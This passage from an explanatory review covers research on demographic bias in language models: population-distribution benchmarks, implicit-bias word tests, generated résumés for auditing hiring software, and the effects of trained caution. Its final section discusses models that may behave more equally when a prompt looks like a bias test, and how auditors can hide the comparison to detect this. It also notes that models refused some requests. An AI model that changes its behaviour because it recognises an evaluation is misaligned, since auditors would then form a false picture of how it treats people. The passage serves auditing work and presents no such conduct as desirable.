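Here P is the real distribution and M the model's. The baseline is a guess that needs almost no knowledge. It gives every answer the same probability or, if that comes closer on a yes-or-no question, gives everyone the more common answer. A score of 100 means that the model's error is no larger than the survey's own sampling error. These were the best average scores:

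| Way of asking | One fact about the person | Two to five facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the answer probabilities | 22 | 17 |
| Asking for the probability | 41 | 33 |

The two ways of asking about marijuana use produce scores that differ by a factor of nearly two, so they don't retrieve the same distribution, and no single number represents "the model's belief". Stories give a third distribution, and repeated draws from a model can be far from the distribution it writes out on request. An auditor who reports a model's belief about a group should say which question produced the figure.

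### What a low score leaves open

Plečko and colleagues also tested two closed models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the harder tasks, and both beat the open-weight models. But a prediction that gave everyone the true overall average, with no difference between groups, scored 46. If that score were used as the zero point, every model would score close to zero. The researchers conclude that these models have no robust knowledge of real distributions.

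That conclusion is fair for the probabilities, but it doesn't settle what the models know about gaps between groups. Suppose 8% of group A and 12% of group B use a drug, and the groups are equally large. Four predictions would score as follows:

| Prediction | Group A | Group B | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 8% | 12% | 4 points | 100 |
| Nobody uses the drug | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
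| The overall average for everyone | 10% | 10% | 0 | 80 |
| Every figure 10 points too high | 18% | 22% | 4 points | 0 |

The last prediction gets the gap between the groups exactly right but scores 0, while the one that ignores the groups scores 80. A model that scores low on this benchmark may therefore still predict accurately which group uses more and by how much. The benchmark wasn't built to measure gaps, so an auditor who cares about disparities needs a separate score for them.

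The levels proved hard to fix in two follow-up tests. The researchers let GPT-4.1 search the web on eleven tasks where it had scored zero, eight of them about marijuana use, and it scored zero on all eleven again. They also trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on 2,500 short stories about people drawn from the drug-use survey, so the stories contained roughly the right proportions of users. The training improved scores on some of the simpler tasks, but both models still scored zero on all 33 drug-use tasks when the question gave several facts and asked for a probability. The researchers scored the models' answers but did not test new stories, so the training could have made the stories more realistic without improving the answers.

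The generated distribution still matters, because some people use the text itself. A lecturer who uses generated patient cases, for example, isn't helped by a better estimate that the model gives only when asked a different question. The claim about the text also doesn't depend on any claim about what the model believes.

### Newer models and group differences

Later work supports the distinction between levels and gaps. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models with a baseline that predicts the centre of the survey answers for every group. The models beat the baseline's accuracy in only 7 of 164 combinations, but they beat it in 134 on a separate score for structure, where the baseline gets zero. This pattern is expected if models reproduce some of the differences between groups but get the overall level wrong.

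Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, avoided the problem of levels by giving the models the national result. He asked Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 how a particular group, such as an age band, had answered recent European opinion surveys. In 382 cases, the group's real result differed from the national one by too much to be sampling noise. The models got the direction of that difference right 79% to 83% of the time, counting an unchanged national figure as half right. When they changed the figure, they were right 87% to 88% of the time.

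On a smaller set of newer surveys, the models' answers were also about a quarter closer to the real ones than the national figure was. Most of those questions repeat ones from earlier years, so the models may have seen older results in training. Imam sells a competing model, which gives him no reason to flatter Claude. The best current models therefore appear to have learned a good deal about the direction of group differences, at least in opinion surveys and when they are given the average. The health records generated by Anderson and colleagues partly support this, since both of their models correctly made Colorado healthier than Mississippi, though they slightly exaggerated the difference.

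### Whether stated probabilities guide decisions

A stored estimate matters more if the model acts on it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose two tests of whether it does, which need only the model's answers. They ask the model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, what to do about the same patient.

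If the stated probability reflects everything the model has picked up about the patient, the decision shouldn't reveal anything more about who is ill. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of diabetes for each of 200 patients, 60 of whom have it, and orders a blood test for 100 of the patients. If 40 of those tested have diabetes, compared with 20 of the rest, the decisions contained information that the stated 30% left out. The other test is whether, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill.

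In four medical settings, models' stated probabilities imperfectly summarized the information behind their decisions, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. This is encouraging for anyone who asks models for probabilities. These results don't cover frequencies in generated stories, but the same method could test them. An auditor could replace the stated probability with the share of diabetics among generated patients of the same kind, and check how well that share accounts for the model's decisions about real records.

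### From one task to another

Before drawing conclusions about a model's decisions from the people it generates, it helps to know how well one kind of generated text predicts another. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, ran three standard short tests of gender and occupation on seven models. One test compares how likely a model is to follow "accountant is" with a male or a female word. They then had the same models write bedtime stories, profiles of software users and exercises for English learners, each about a person in one of 40 occupations.

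They scored the results with three measures. If m and f are the male and female shares in an occupation, neutrality is the average of |m − f| and skew is the average of m − f. The stereotype score is the average of the share that fits the occupation's stereotype minus the share that goes against it. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another in the same task. For example, a model that makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man has a skew of 0 but a neutrality score of 1, the worst possible.

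Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three short tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and measure, while a model picked at random would have been the least biased in three on average. The published version by Lum and colleagues (2025) reports no significant correlation, which is the result *Once Upon a Bias* cites. With seven models, as in the earlier version, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant, so the evidence is better at ruling out a strong correlation than a weak one.

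Results from the realistic tasks also agreed poorly with each other. A model that wrote balanced profiles of software users didn't necessarily write balanced bedtime stories. These tasks only measure generated text, so they don't test decisions. But if results from user profiles don't carry over to bedtime stories, an auditor shouldn't assume that they carry over to hiring decisions.

### Models that reject stereotypes and still use them

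Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, compared models' statements about stereotypes with their behavior in less obvious tasks. A later version appeared in PNAS in 2025. GPT-4 correctly declined to choose on 98% of test questions that asked about two people without giving enough information to answer.

The researchers then gave eight models lists of words and had them write one of two group names after each word. If the groups are boys and girls and the words are school subjects, the score is

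bias = (science share of the boys' words) + (humanities share of the girls' words) − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete one. In one typical reply, GPT-4 assigned five sciences and two humanities to boys, and two sciences and five humanities to girls, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the groups were "black" and "white", it assigned all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive words to "white", for a score of 1.

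In the decision tests, each model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them to two roles. GPT-4 wrote about Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and tended to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben lead one on management. Across the eight models, decisions showed a statistically significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. On average, the decisions went against the disadvantaged group, although they favoured gay candidates. The models refused about a fifth of the requests.

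This is good evidence that a model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still follow it elsewhere. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) later used similar word lists and found the same pattern. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender".

It is less certain how well the word lists predict decisions. The strongest racial associations involved the words "black" and "dark", which have gloomy meanings unrelated to race, and the associations were weaker with African and Arab names. Bai and colleagues found that the odds of a biased decision were about 2.7 times as high for each extra point in the word score. But they had GPT-4 do both tasks in one conversation, so the word list was already in the context when the model decided. The result shows consistency within a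 conversation, and an auditor who gives the two tasks separately may find a weaker connection.

The form of the decision also matters. The researchers found less bias when GPT-4 judged one person at a time and answered yes or no, but it still agreed to far more of the unfavourable assignments for disadvantaged groups (85%) than for other groups (59%). For favourable assignments, the figures were 97% and 93%.

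Researchers call these biases implicit, by analogy with tests of human associations, but Bai and colleagues warn that the scores do not measure conscious or unconscious states. Whether a model can identify the bias depends on what it is asked. GPT-4 largely failed to find bias when asked to moderate its own replies, but in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its word pairs as soon as it was asked how it might be wrong.

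The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) treats word associations, generated text and decisions as three separate places where implicit bias can appear. Generated people are a form of generated text, and the Julia and Ben test mixes generated text with decisions. If the model writes a profile that makes Julia an event planner, putting her in charge of the wedding workshop is a sensible decision given that profile, and the stereotyping happened when the model wrote the profile.

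### Predicting a disparity and acting on it

A model might generate people with unequal lives because real lives are unequal, and still treat people equally when making decisions. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, test whether models make this distinction. Their benchmark has 697 pairs of candidates with identical qualifications and different demographics, in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. For each pair, the model is asked which candidate is likely to get the better outcome and which one should get it.

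The researchers take equal treatment as the goal for decisions, but acknowledge that this is contested because, under some theories of justice, it is right to favour the disadvantaged candidate when qualifications are equal. For predictions, a difference can be appropriate because discrimination exists. Their main measure is the share of equal answers to "who should" minus the share of equal answers to "who is likely". It averaged +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, +0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −0.14 for GPT-5.5.

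The underlying rates are easier to interpret. For pairs that differed in race, often along with other attributes, the models treated the candidates unequally this often:

| Model | When predicting | When deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 22% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 17% |

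For four of the six models, a prediction of inequality was a poor guide to the model's decision. An invented life seems closer to a prediction than to a decision, because the model is describing what such a person might be like rather than judging what the person deserves. If so, generated people will often show larger gaps than the same model's decisions. This benchmark doesn't test that directly, since the models wrote no life stories.

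GPT-5.5, by contrast, almost never predicted a disparity but treated candidates unequally in 17% of decisions. This is partly because 255 of the scenarios included an instruction to choose one candidate when the model was deciding, but not when it was predicting. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's average separation rose from −0.14 to +0.02.

Forced choices also depend on the order of the candidates. The candidate from the privileged group always came first in the main experiment, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's unequal decisions seemed to favour that group. When the researchers reversed the order, every model favoured whoever came first. Averaged over both orders, the hiring choices of all six models leaned towards the disadvantaged candidate, so an audit that used only one order could get the direction of the bias wrong.

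The exact scores also depend on the prompt's wording. In a simplified prompt, removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" moved a model's average by as much as 0.46. The researchers recommend comparing models under one fixed prompt rather than treating the score as an absolute measure.

### Generated people as test cases for a hiring system

Auditors can also use generated people to test systems that make decisions. An employer that wants to check its screening software for sex bias can have a language model generate a thousand applicants and see which ones the software accepts. But the model may give one group stronger qualifications. In the résumé experiment with GPT-4o mini, women's résumés listed less experience than men's before any were scored.

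Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe this confound: if one process writes both versions of a résumé, an unintended change in apparent qualifications can look like bias in the screening system. Exchanging the names shows how large the problem is. Suppose a system gives these average scores, invented for illustration:

| | With a man's name | With a woman's name |
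|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 80 | 78 |
| Résumé written for a woman | 77 | 75 |

A simple comparison of men with women shows a gap of 5 points (80 against 75). Only 2 of those points come from the screening system's response to the name. The other 3 come from the résumés and would remain even if the system ignored names completely.

Which figure matters depends on the question. An employer testing its software needs the 2-point figure. If applicants have a language model write their résumés and employers have software read them, applicants experience all 5 points. Even the 2-point figure may be incomplete, because a résumé written for a woman can contain traces of her gender after her name is removed. The classifier that Leininger and colleagues trained on résumés without names could still identify the original name's gender, and a screening system might pick up the same traces.

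Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, first have language models write a résumé with no sign of identity. The models then make versions that each add one signal, such as age or disability, with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. The pool also includes applicants who don't fit the job, so that the test can catch systems that wrongly promote or reject people. The models may still change the qualifications despite the instructions, so an auditor should compare the versions line by line. For names and pronouns, an ordinary search-and-replace program is safer than a language model.

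They also recommend that the generator and the screening model come from different families, because a model may rate text in its own style more highly. Using models from different developers doesn't remove the problem completely. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between items, such as consumer goods, with descriptions written by people or by language models. The models chose the items with machine-written descriptions more often than human judges did. If the same is true of résumés, then in an audit that mixes generated applicants with real ones, a preference for machine-written prose could look like a preference between groups.

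### Trained caution

Developers train models to avoid stereotypes and to vary the people in their stories. That training could change the people a model generates without changing its decisions. Training a model to make its fictional chief executives women, for example, may not affect how it assesses a loan application, because that task involves no invented characters. The mostly female chief executives in AP-Bench are therefore no evidence that those models would favour women for the job. Conversely, training a model to ignore race in lending may not change its stories.

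The studies here offer only indirect evidence on this question. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, most models did slightly worse on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race than on the 51 that don't, so trained caution may reduce accuracy somewhat but can't explain the low scores. Tuned assistants in the same study did as well as or better than the base models they came from. In other models, similar training greatly reduced the variety of stories. So training can substantially change what a model writes while leaving its answers to factual questions about as good as before.

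*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what looks like caution. A real respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education, agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. The model playing him strongly disagreed. On half of the 16 questions, the models argued for the same side whatever the respondent's background. The researchers attribute this to training on human preferences, but they didn't test the same models before that training, so the cause could also be the text the models were first trained on. GPT-5.5's refusal to predict disparities could likewise come from either source.

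A proper test would use an open model with published intermediate versions. The auditor would give the same prompts to the versions before and after preference training, and collect generated people and loan decisions from each. If the gap in incomes shrank but the gap in loan approvals didn't, the training would have changed how the model describes people but not how it decides on their loans.

### Tests that look like tests

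A model may also answer differently if the prompt looks like a bias test. Presenting two candidates with identical records but different races makes the test obvious. A request for a single invented person is much less conspicuous, which is an advantage of auditing this way, though asking for the character's race, religion and sexual orientation reduces that advantage.

The bias tests described here weren't designed to detect whether a model treats people equally because it recognises a test, but some of their results bear on the question. If GPT-4 had been doing this, it should have shown the least bias when both people appeared side by side. Bai and colleagues instead found more bias in the side-by-side decisions than in the yes-or-no ones. However, their questions were deliberately mild, and one about a workshop on weddings, for example, may not look like a test. Bhargava and colleagues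 got about 6 percentage points fewer equal answers when they gave the candidates names. Names make a case look more like a real application, so this result fits the idea that artificial cases encourage caution, but names also bring in their own associations.

An auditor can check for this by hiding the comparison. The auditor first sends the screening request in the actual product's wording, with one applicant per call and the groups spread over many calls, and then sends it again with matched applicants side by side. If unequal treatment appears only when the comparison is hidden, the side-by-side test is probably measuring the model's caution. The two formats differ in other ways, so the auditor should also run both with pairs of applicants from the same group and subtract any difference those pairs produce.
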